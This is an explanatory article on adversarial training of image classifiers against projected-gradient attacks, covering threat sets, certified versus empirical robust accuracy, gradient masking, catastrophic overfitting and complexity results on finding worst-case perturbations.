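# Does training against projected-gradient attacks make a network robust to every attack in the threat set?

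## Background: threat sets, PGD training and three meanings of "robust"

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Image classifiers are the standard case. In a well-known demonstration described by OpenAI, a small calculated change to a picture of a panda makes the classifier report a gibbon with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed this change for GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, altering each pixel by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file records.

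Random noise of the same size does far less damage. We can see why in a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so the changes largely cancel. An image has many thousands of pixels, so an attacker's changes can be too small to see and still add up to a large change in the output.

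Stronger attacks have broken many of the defences that researchers have proposed. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up. Throughout training, the developer generates adversarial examples against the network and trains it on them with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack does significantly better, so a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand other attacks too. Whether it does depends partly on which other attacks are considered.

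### The threat set

No claim of robustness makes sense without a limit on the attacker, since someone who may repaint the whole picture can fool any classifier. Where pixel values run from 0 to 1, as Mądry and colleagues point out, permission to change each pixel by more than 0.5 already lets the attacker turn every image a uniform grey. The threat set, written S, is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to an input x. Most work defines it by a norm, a measure of the size of δ, and admits every change whose norm is at most some ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

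$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single pixel. By convention, ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed.

The choice of norm determines which changes to an image count as small. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel in one of these images by 0.3 is a change of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 8.4 in ℓ2, 235.2 in ℓ1 and 784 in ℓ0. Flipping a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in all four. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 therefore allows the shift but not the flipped pixel, while an ℓ0 limit of ten pixels does the reverse.

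### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how badly the network does on an image x with correct label y. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss the most for a given image and network. In the outer minimisation, the developer adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data distribution 𝒟.

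If the inner maximum is small, nothing in the threat set fools the network, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, lets one say how small is small enough. Write z_i for the score that the network gives class i. The loss is then

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,z_i - z_y}\Big)$$

If some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct class, then one of the exponentials in the loss is at least 1, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An image whose true inner maximum is below 0.69 therefore has no adversarial example anywhere in the threat set. If the true inner maximum averages 0.07 over a set of test images, at most about a tenth of them can have an adversarial example, because each one that does has a maximum of at least 0.69.

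A network can classify an input correctly even when its cross-entropy loss is well above 0.69, for example when ten classes are nearly tied and the correct one is slightly ahead. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that an attack can increase in place of misclassification, which is either true or false.

### The PGD attack and its one-step ancestor

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size in reasonable time, so a training procedure needs an estimate. PGD supplies one by repeated small steps. Under an ℓ∞ limit the update is

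$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x is the original image and xᵗ is the attacker's version of it after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL records, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function discards the magnitudes and keeps the directions, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α, the step size. The projection Π then returns the result to the nearest point of the threat set. For ℓ∞ this is plain clipping: a pixel that began at 0.50 under a limit of 0.3 may range from 0.20 to 0.80, and a step that carries it to 0.805 leaves it at 0.80. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss. The attacker is going uphill.)

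Each run begins at a random point of the threat set. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, which is enough to reach the edge of its range from the original value but not to cross the full range of 0.6. Because the starting point therefore affects where a run can end, a careful evaluation restarts the attack from several random points and counts the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Their trained MNIST network classified 93.2% of test images correctly under one run of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps each. They saw no benefit in restarts during training, because the attack draws a new starting point each time an image is reused.

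The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes one step of the full size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM treats the loss as linear around x. On a linear surface, each pixel changes the loss by its own change times its slope, so the attacker does best by pushing every pixel to its limit in the direction that increases the loss. For logistic regression, this finds the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues had a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. A deep network's loss curves within the threat set, so a single long step can miss errors that many short steps find.

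In PGD training, the developer runs PGD against the current network for each batch of images, then updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack has found an exact maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks. They rely instead on observing that the loss on adversarial examples falls steadily during training, but they measure that loss only at the points PGD finds.

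FGSM training had already shown that a network can resist the attack it was trained on and still fail against another attack in the same threat set. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later trained networks the same way with large ε and found that they had no robustness to PGD under the same limit on the attacker. The networks had overfitted to the narrow family of perturbations that FGSM produces. (At small ε, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM finds points near those that PGD finds, so it is a reasonable training attack.) One mechanism behind such failures is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards its errors although the errors remain. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a network can overfit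 in this way to whatever attack it was trained on, even one thought to be the strongest available. This concern also applies to PGD, although it is a much better attack than FGSM.

### Three claims

Calling a network "robust" can mean three things. It can mean that no gradient attack, also called a first-order attack, finds an error in the threat set. Such an attack uses the network's outputs and their gradients with respect to the input. It can also mean that no known attack finds an error, whether or not the attack uses gradients. Or it can mean that the threat set contains no errors, so no allowed perturbation succeeds.

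Mądry and colleagues make all three claims in one argument. Their conjecture, which rests on measurements of the loss surface, concerns attackers who use only gradients. A page later they write that a network robust to PGD will withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches", which is a claim about known attacks. They also recommend the min-max objective, arguing that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule out isolated points of much higher loss. But the guarantee applies to the objective computed with the true maximum loss, and they trained their networks with PGD's estimate of that maximum.

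If no allowed perturbation succeeds, then no attack of any kind does. Robustness to every gradient method and robustness to every current attack are both weaker claims, and neither implies the other. A network that defeats every present and future gradient method could still fail against random search, and one that survives every current attack may fail against a gradient method devised next year. A small true inner maximum establishes the claim about every allowed perturbation, whereas a small loss under PGD shows only that PGD failed with those settings. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". One has to show that no attack works, and even a long list of failed attacks falls short of showing that.

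### Certified, true and empirical robust accuracy

The true inner maximum is out of reach for most networks, but one can trap it between two numbers that are not. Any perturbation that an attack finds is a member of the threat set, so its loss cannot exceed the worst case. From the other side, a relaxation (a simpler over-estimate of what the network can output over the threat set) gives a loss that the worst case cannot exceed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use this ordering to sort training methods:

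$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst case}} \;\le\; L_{\text{relaxation}}$$

PGD training lowers the left-hand quantity, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training lowers the right-hand quantity, which is an upper bound, or an estimate built from it. Lowering the upper bound far enough must also lower the worst-case loss. PGD training gives no such guarantee, because the loss that PGD finds can fall either because the errors are gone or because PGD no longer finds them, and the training loss looks the same in both cases.

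Counting images instead of measuring loss reverses the order:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change in the threat set. Certified robust accuracy is the share for which there is a proof of this, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and on which the attacks tried find no error. It is an upper bound, because no attack in the threat set can succeed on an image that the network classifies correctly under every change. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, define true robust accuracy in the same way but use the word "empirical" for the certified share.

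If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 test images without any attack, and an attack causes errors on 30 more, its empirical robust accuracy is 60%. If a verification program then proves 45 of the remaining 60 images safe and can't decide the other 15, the network's certified robust accuracy is 45%. The true robust accuracy is somewhere from 45% to 60%. The two percentages don't show whether the 15 undecided images have errors that the attack missed, or are safe but the relaxation is too loose to prove it.

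More work can narrow the gap from either end. A second attack that breaks 4 of the 15 would lower the ceiling to 56%. If it breaks none, the ceiling stays at 60% and we learn little, especially if the two attacks are similar. A tighter relaxation might prove 6 more images safe and raise the floor to 51%. A complete verifier, a program that either proves an input robust or returns a perturbation that breaks it, would settle all 15 given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with network size.

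The gap also makes networks hard to rank. Suppose a second network has 55% empirical and 50% certified robust accuracy. Its empirical accuracy is lower than the first network's but its certified accuracy is higher, so either network may have the higher true robust accuracy.

Maleki and colleagues report results for one MNIST network under an ℓ∞ limit. Its true robust accuracy could be no higher than 48%. A relaxation that needs little compute certified 14% of the inputs, one that needs more certified 22%, and the two combined certified 36%. Someone who saw only the 14% figure might have called the network fragile.

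A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, and anybody can confirm it by running the network on the perturbed input. A failed attack is weak evidence by itself; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, gives this as the reason for using several random starts. A proof rules out every attack on an image within the stated threat set, while a failed proof leaves the question open. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs cover only the particular images tested, which percentages tend to hide. A 45% certified share does not establish whether the network is robust on the next image.

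PGD-trained networks usually show a wide gap between their robustness to tested attacks and the robustness that can be certified. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe them as far more resistant to attack than ordinarily trained networks, but without certifiable guarantees and possibly vulnerable to stronger attacks.

### Failures outside the threat set

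A network can also fail under attacks that its robustness claim doesn't cover. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the network. An attack refutes this claim by pushing accuracy below 90% within that limit. Fooling the network by changing pixels by 0.05 or rotating the image does not refute it. Carlini and colleagues call such results important and useful because they show that a defence may be worth little in practice, but do not count them as breaks.

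The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network drops sharply once the limit passes 0.3, the value used in training. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter mention that rotating and shifting an image is enough to fool state-of-the-art vision models. Neither result is evidence that PGD misses attacks within the set it searches. The second would be if the network had been trained with PGD over rotations and shifts and then failed on a rotation that the search had missed.

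## Measurements of the loss surface: the original case for a universal attacker

PGD increases the loss from its starting point until it reaches a local maximum, where no small allowed step raises the loss further. This maximum may not be the highest in the threat set. Earlier researchers therefore considered the inner maximisation intractable and used linear approximations such as FGSM instead. Mądry and colleagues argued that the problem is easier than it looks, because the many local maxima that PGD reaches have nearly the same loss.

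They conjecture from that observation that other gradient attackers "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They don't quantify "significantly", so an attack that breaks one or two per cent more of the test images doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true. They cannot exclude isolated, much higher maxima, but they argue that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

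They explain why that should be enough by analogy with cryptography. Cryptographers usually promise security only against attackers whose computations take at most polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Mądry and colleagues instead limit the attacker to gradient methods. They argue that researchers did not yet understand the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems, but that nearly everyone in the field optimises with gradients, so gradient attacks are the ones to expect in practice.

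The analogy with cryptography is imperfect in two ways. A polynomial time limit covers every algorithm that runs within it, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas a limit to gradient methods excludes random search, which anyone can run on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers also usually derive security from a stated assumption that a particular problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. Mądry and colleagues had no such derivation and relied on experiments.

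### A hundred thousand restarts

Madry and colleagues ran PGD on five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started from 100,000 random points in the threat set around each image and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For each dataset, they compared an ordinarily trained network with a PGD-trained one. On both networks, the final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster with no outliers, and the cluster was much lower on the PGD-trained network.

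The runs ended at many different maxima. Pairs of maxima were about as far apart as two random points of the threat set would be, and the angles between them were close to 90°. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Along the straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. These measurements suggest that the surface is a high plateau with many peaks of similar height.

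Mądry and colleagues then attacked their trained networks in several ways. The table shows the share of test images that the networks still classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the limit of 8/255 means that each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
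| Strongest PGD attack they ran | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| Strongest attack computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

These results give the conjecture limited support. Replacing cross-entropy with another surrogate loss did not strengthen the attack, and the most damaging attack on either network was more PGD. But every attack in the table follows the gradients of the network or of a copy, so the results provide little evidence about the broader claim that PGD training protects against "all current approaches".

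The MNIST results are also in slight tension with the restart experiment, where increasing the number of 40-step runs from one to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. If every run on an image ended at the same loss, restarts would not lower accuracy. One explanation is that even closely clustered losses can fall on both sides of the point where the network misclassifies the image, so only some runs cause an error. Another is that five images were too few. If 4% of test images had a higher maximum that PGD reaches only occasionally, five images picked at random would include none of them about 82% of the time.

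### How much the restarts can rule out

If PGD never finds a higher maximum on an image in 100,000 runs, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. This doesn't limit how high such a maximum could be.

In many dimensions, a region can span most of every axis and still be very hard to hit at random. Suppose PGD would reach a much higher maximum from any start inside a box that spans 98% of each pixel's allowed range. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the box fills 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the threat set, or about one part in 7.6 million. A hundred thousand random starts would have roughly a 1% chance of landing in it. The set of starts that lead to a real maximum won't be a box, and it may be far larger because gradients can guide a run from a long way off, but the restarts don't show whether it is.

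Random starts also differ less in the network's output than their distance in pixels suggests. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) compared the class scores that a robust CIFAR-10 network gave at different starting points. Between uniformly random starts, the scores differed by 0.38 on average. They then picked random weights for the classes, took two gradient steps to raise the weighted sum of the scores, and started PGD from there. Between these starts, the scores differed by 6.41.

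The new starting points lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45% with the same number of gradient computations. The accuracy of their MNIST network fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%. Uniform restarts had evidently sampled a narrow part of the network's behaviour and missed some errors that gradients can find. But the drops in accuracy are small enough that the conjecture could still hold, and Tashiro and colleagues also used PGD, with a better way of choosing starting points.

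### Training against one's own attack

A second difficulty has to do with where the PGD-trained network came from. Its developer had spent the whole of training adjusting the weights until PGD failed on it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, express the problem with a quantity they call obscurity. Let L(θ) be the true worst-case loss of a network with weights θ, averaged over the data, and let L̂(θ, f) be the average loss that an attack f manages to find. Then

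$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

Adversarial training can lower L̂, the loss that PGD finds, by raising the obscurity instead of lowering the true loss. If L̂ falls from 1.9 to 0.3 while the true loss stays at 2.0, obscurity rises from 0.1 to 1.7 and the network is no safer. Restarting PGD on the trained network does not distinguish a robust network from one whose errors PGD misses, because the final losses would form a low, narrow cluster in both cases.

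Researchers have shown that training against a one-step attack can defeat that attack without making the network robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that one-step training has at least two very different best solutions if the network is flexible enough. In one, the loss is near zero everywhere in the threat set, including at the FGSM point. In the other, which they call a degenerate minimum, the loss curves so sharply around the image that FGSM's linear approximation no longer fits, so the loss is near zero at the FGSM point while the worst-case loss remains high.

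They found it in a large network, Inception v3, that other researchers had trained against a one-step attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on an ordinarily trained Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The gradients were larger on average after adversarial training, 0.17 against 0.10, but they had become a poor guide to the surrounding surface. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

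One-step perturbations computed on the trained network itself caused errors on 26.6% of 10,000 test images, while perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. An attacker without access to the network was therefore doing better than one with full access, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. Training had also weakened the attack, so perturbations computed on the trained network were less effective against other networks. An undefended Inception v4 erred on 39.2% of images with perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3, but on only 31.1% with perturbations computed on the trained one.

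### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues called one form of this failure label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. Later work focused on how suddenly the failure can occur. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named it catastrophic overfitting. A network gains some robustness during one-step training and then loses it, often within one epoch (one pass through the training data).

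Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM was maximizing the loss almost as well as PGD. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point of the threat set fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image no longer carried much information about the rest of the set.

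They reproduced the failure in a network with only a single convolutional layer of four small filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. The failure is not limited to FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also reports it for training on a one-step version of DeepFool, another gradient attack.

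Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Between one saved copy and the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and moved in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights. The network lost 69–77% of its robustness along this path, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, so training had almost nothing to push the weights back.

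A network trained against a one-step attack can also mask its gradients from a short multi-step attack. After the collapse, Pan measured robust accuracy rising to 86% under three-step PGD, even though ten-step PGD could break the same network almost every time.

### Training with more steps

Whether multi-step training fails in this way depends on the number of steps and on ε. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. They then measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction within the threat set:

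$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

γ was of the order of 10 after training with one or two steps, and of the order of 0.1 with four or more. Since an error requires a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, a departure of 10 makes the linear prediction worthless, while one of 0.1 leaves it fairly accurate. This finding favours multi-step training, but Qin and colleagues also used 50 steps of PGD to search for the maximum in the formula for γ, so a sharp peak that gradients do not lead to would be missing from γ as well.

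Two-step training can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained each kind of network five times and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points. The second dataset below, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers.

| Training attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | SVHN, ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% | 14.30% |
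| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% | 38.32% |

At a limit of 16/255, the standard deviation of the two-step result was 14 percentage points, larger than the average, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. For ten-step training, the standard deviation was about half a point. Seven steps also seem to be enough to prevent collapse at the usual limit. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports 200 epochs of seven-step training on CIFAR-10 without a collapse, under conditions in which FGSM training failed. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a new attack for fast adversarial training, describes catastrophic overfitting as more common in single-step training rather than exclusive to it.

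PGD training in its standard form does not show the sudden failure that ruins one-step training. This is only limited reassurance, because researchers detect a collapse by running a stronger attack than the one used in training, and for ten-step PGD the stronger attack in these experiments was a longer run of PGD. Evidence from outside gradient search matters more here. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention that exact and other formal methods had verified robustness in small adversarially trained networks.

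A gradual version of the problem does appear with multi-step training. Qin and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with ordinary adversarial training and one with a penalty on γ. Under a strong gradient attack, the adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate, at 53.96% against 52.99%. Under their strongest attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn, it was less accurate, at 48.79% against 51.13%, though neither network came close to collapsing.

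### Later studies of the surface

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) gives a mathematical reason why gradient attacks might work well early in training. If the inputs are small enough in scale, the surface that the attack searches during this phase has a single local optimum, which must then be the global one. In the paper's simulations, an attack that starts at a bad point can still escape it easily after a few epochs of adversarial training, but escaping becomes much harder after many epochs. This suggests that gradient search is least reliable at the end of training, when developers evaluate networks.

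Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied a different surface: the worst-case loss as a function of the network's weights. This is the surface on which the outer minimisation takes place. For two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, they prove that

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le a\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon b$$

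Here L_ε is the worst-case loss, and a and b are constants that limit how fast the ordinary loss gradient changes with the weights and with the input. As the two weight settings approach each other, only the first term on the right vanishes. A tiny change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient then jumps. The possible size of this jump grows with ε.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger ε made it harder for training to leave its starting region and led it to sharper minima, where small changes in the weights raise the loss more. Raising and lowering ε in cycles during training gave better robust accuracy than keeping it fixed. These results complicate Mądry and colleagues' reading of a falling training loss as a sign that PGD training solves the min-max problem. They give no evidence on whether maxima over the inputs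 cluster. Because Liu and colleagues used PGD to estimate the worst-case loss, their measured surface also omits any error that PGD misses.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) studied adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. It found that networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and gradient alignment along PGD runs.

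### Repairs

One-step training takes so much less compute than PGD training that researchers have kept trying to make it reliable. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point and obtained a CIFAR-10 network with 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 after six minutes of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then showed that the random start only raises the ε at which training fails. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. The random-start version worked up to 9/255, but its accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255.

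Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed why random starts helped. Wong and colleagues had suggested that they give the network more varied perturbations to learn from. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on PGD examples after pushing every pixel change to the limit in one direction or the other, which removes all perturbations from the interior of the threat set. The network reached 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety of this kind was not the reason. A random start also shortens the average perturbation, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random-start version, with 45.35% against 45.60% when they stopped training before any collapse.

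Their fix, GradAlign, penalizes disagreement between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. At 16/255, FGSM training with this penalty reached 28.88%, compared with zero for both plain and random-start FGSM and 33.24% for ten-step PGD training. The penalty makes training about three times slower than FGSM alone. Adding more noise takes less compute, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM, the leading method of that kind, still collapses at larger ε. The paper tries certified-training methods as a remedy instead.

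Other researchers have changed the loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use the fact that cross-entropy has limited curvature as a function of the class scores z. For a given perturbation that changes the scores by Δz, this gives

$$L(z+\Delta z) \le L(z) + \Delta z^{\top}\nabla_z L(z) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta z\|_2^2$$

Training on the right-hand side improved the robustness of existing fast methods. However, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the loss at the perturbation the training attack finds, not at the worst perturbation in the threat set, so it does not cover errors the attack misses.

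*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network has learned to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. On this account, the network comes to rely on patterns in the training perturbations, and a repair has to make it rely on the informative features of the image again.

Pan lets the collapse happen and then undoes it. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD. If accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the method resets the weights to their running average. On CIFAR-10, half the runs collapsed without resets and none collapsed with them. The networks trained with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The method needs additional loss terms to keep the average robust. Resetting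 failed with plain FGSM training, where the average drifted along with the weights.

Pan's method works because ten-step PGD finds the errors that the one-step training attack misses. A developer who already trains on ten-step PGD would need a different check, and running PGD for longer may not be enough if following the gradients does not reach the remaining errors.

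## Theory: how hard the worst case is to find

Restarting PGD cannot show whether the maxima it finds are the highest in the threat set. A proof that gradient ascent finds the true maximum, or that no fast method can, might settle the question. Researchers have proved results of both kinds, but the hardness results apply to worst-case networks, and the guarantees for gradient ascent cover networks much simpler than those used in practice.

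### Finding an error is NP-complete

Most of the hardness results concern ReLU networks. A ReLU is a neuron that computes max(0, x), so it passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. It is active when its input is positive. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function and its maximum is easy to find. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

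In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) asked whether, given a ReLU network and linear limits on its inputs and outputs, some input within the limits produces an output within the limits. They argued that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). If they are right, no fast method can answer the *Reluplex* question in general.

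The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each clause lists three variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of x is then 1 − x, and a single ReLU can check a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

This gives 0 if all three entries are 0, and 1 otherwise. With n clauses, the values of y add up to n only if every clause holds. A program that could quickly decide whether the network can output n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

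There is a catch, because a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause gives 1, even in a puzzle with no solution. The network needs an extra part that rejects such values. Katz and colleagues added one that was supposed to accept only inputs within a tiny distance ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that it also accepts others, such as 2ε. They replaced it with

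$$z = \max\big(0, \tfrac12 - x\big) + \max\big(0, x - \tfrac12\big) - \tfrac12$$

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the proof of a "yes", without showing that one can always write it down in a reasonable number of digits. They used the list of active ReLUs instead. Given that list, a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists, so the whole problem takes polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs. It stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. An extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds that the problem stays hard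 when every activation is a ReLU.

An attacker faces the narrower question of whether the threat set around one image contains an input that the network misclassifies. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that this question is also NP-complete, for ℓ∞ and other norms, if inputs have a fixed number of bits, as image files do. A successful perturbation is a short proof that the answer is yes, but if NP ≠ coNP, as is widely conjectured, there is in general no short proof that the answer is no. This is one reason a failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one.

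### Rough answers and robust training

The size of the smallest change that fools a ReLU network, measured in ℓ1, can be hard to estimate even roughly, whereas many NP-complete problems become easy if a rough answer is enough. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate this size to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n on every network, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

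Their proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. Each set becomes a pixel, and each element becomes a hidden neuron that turns positive only if a pixel whose set contains that element is switched on. The output turns positive only when the chosen sets cover the whole list. The attacker starts from a blank image, and switching on each pixel adds almost 1 to the size of the change, so the smallest successful attack corresponds to the smallest cover. Other researchers had already shown that approximating the smallest cover this closely is NP-hard.

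The argument does not apply to the ℓ∞ limits used in most work on PGD training. An ℓ∞ limit that lets an attacker switch on one pixel also lets it switch on all of them, so the attacker can fool the networks in this proof by brightening the whole image.

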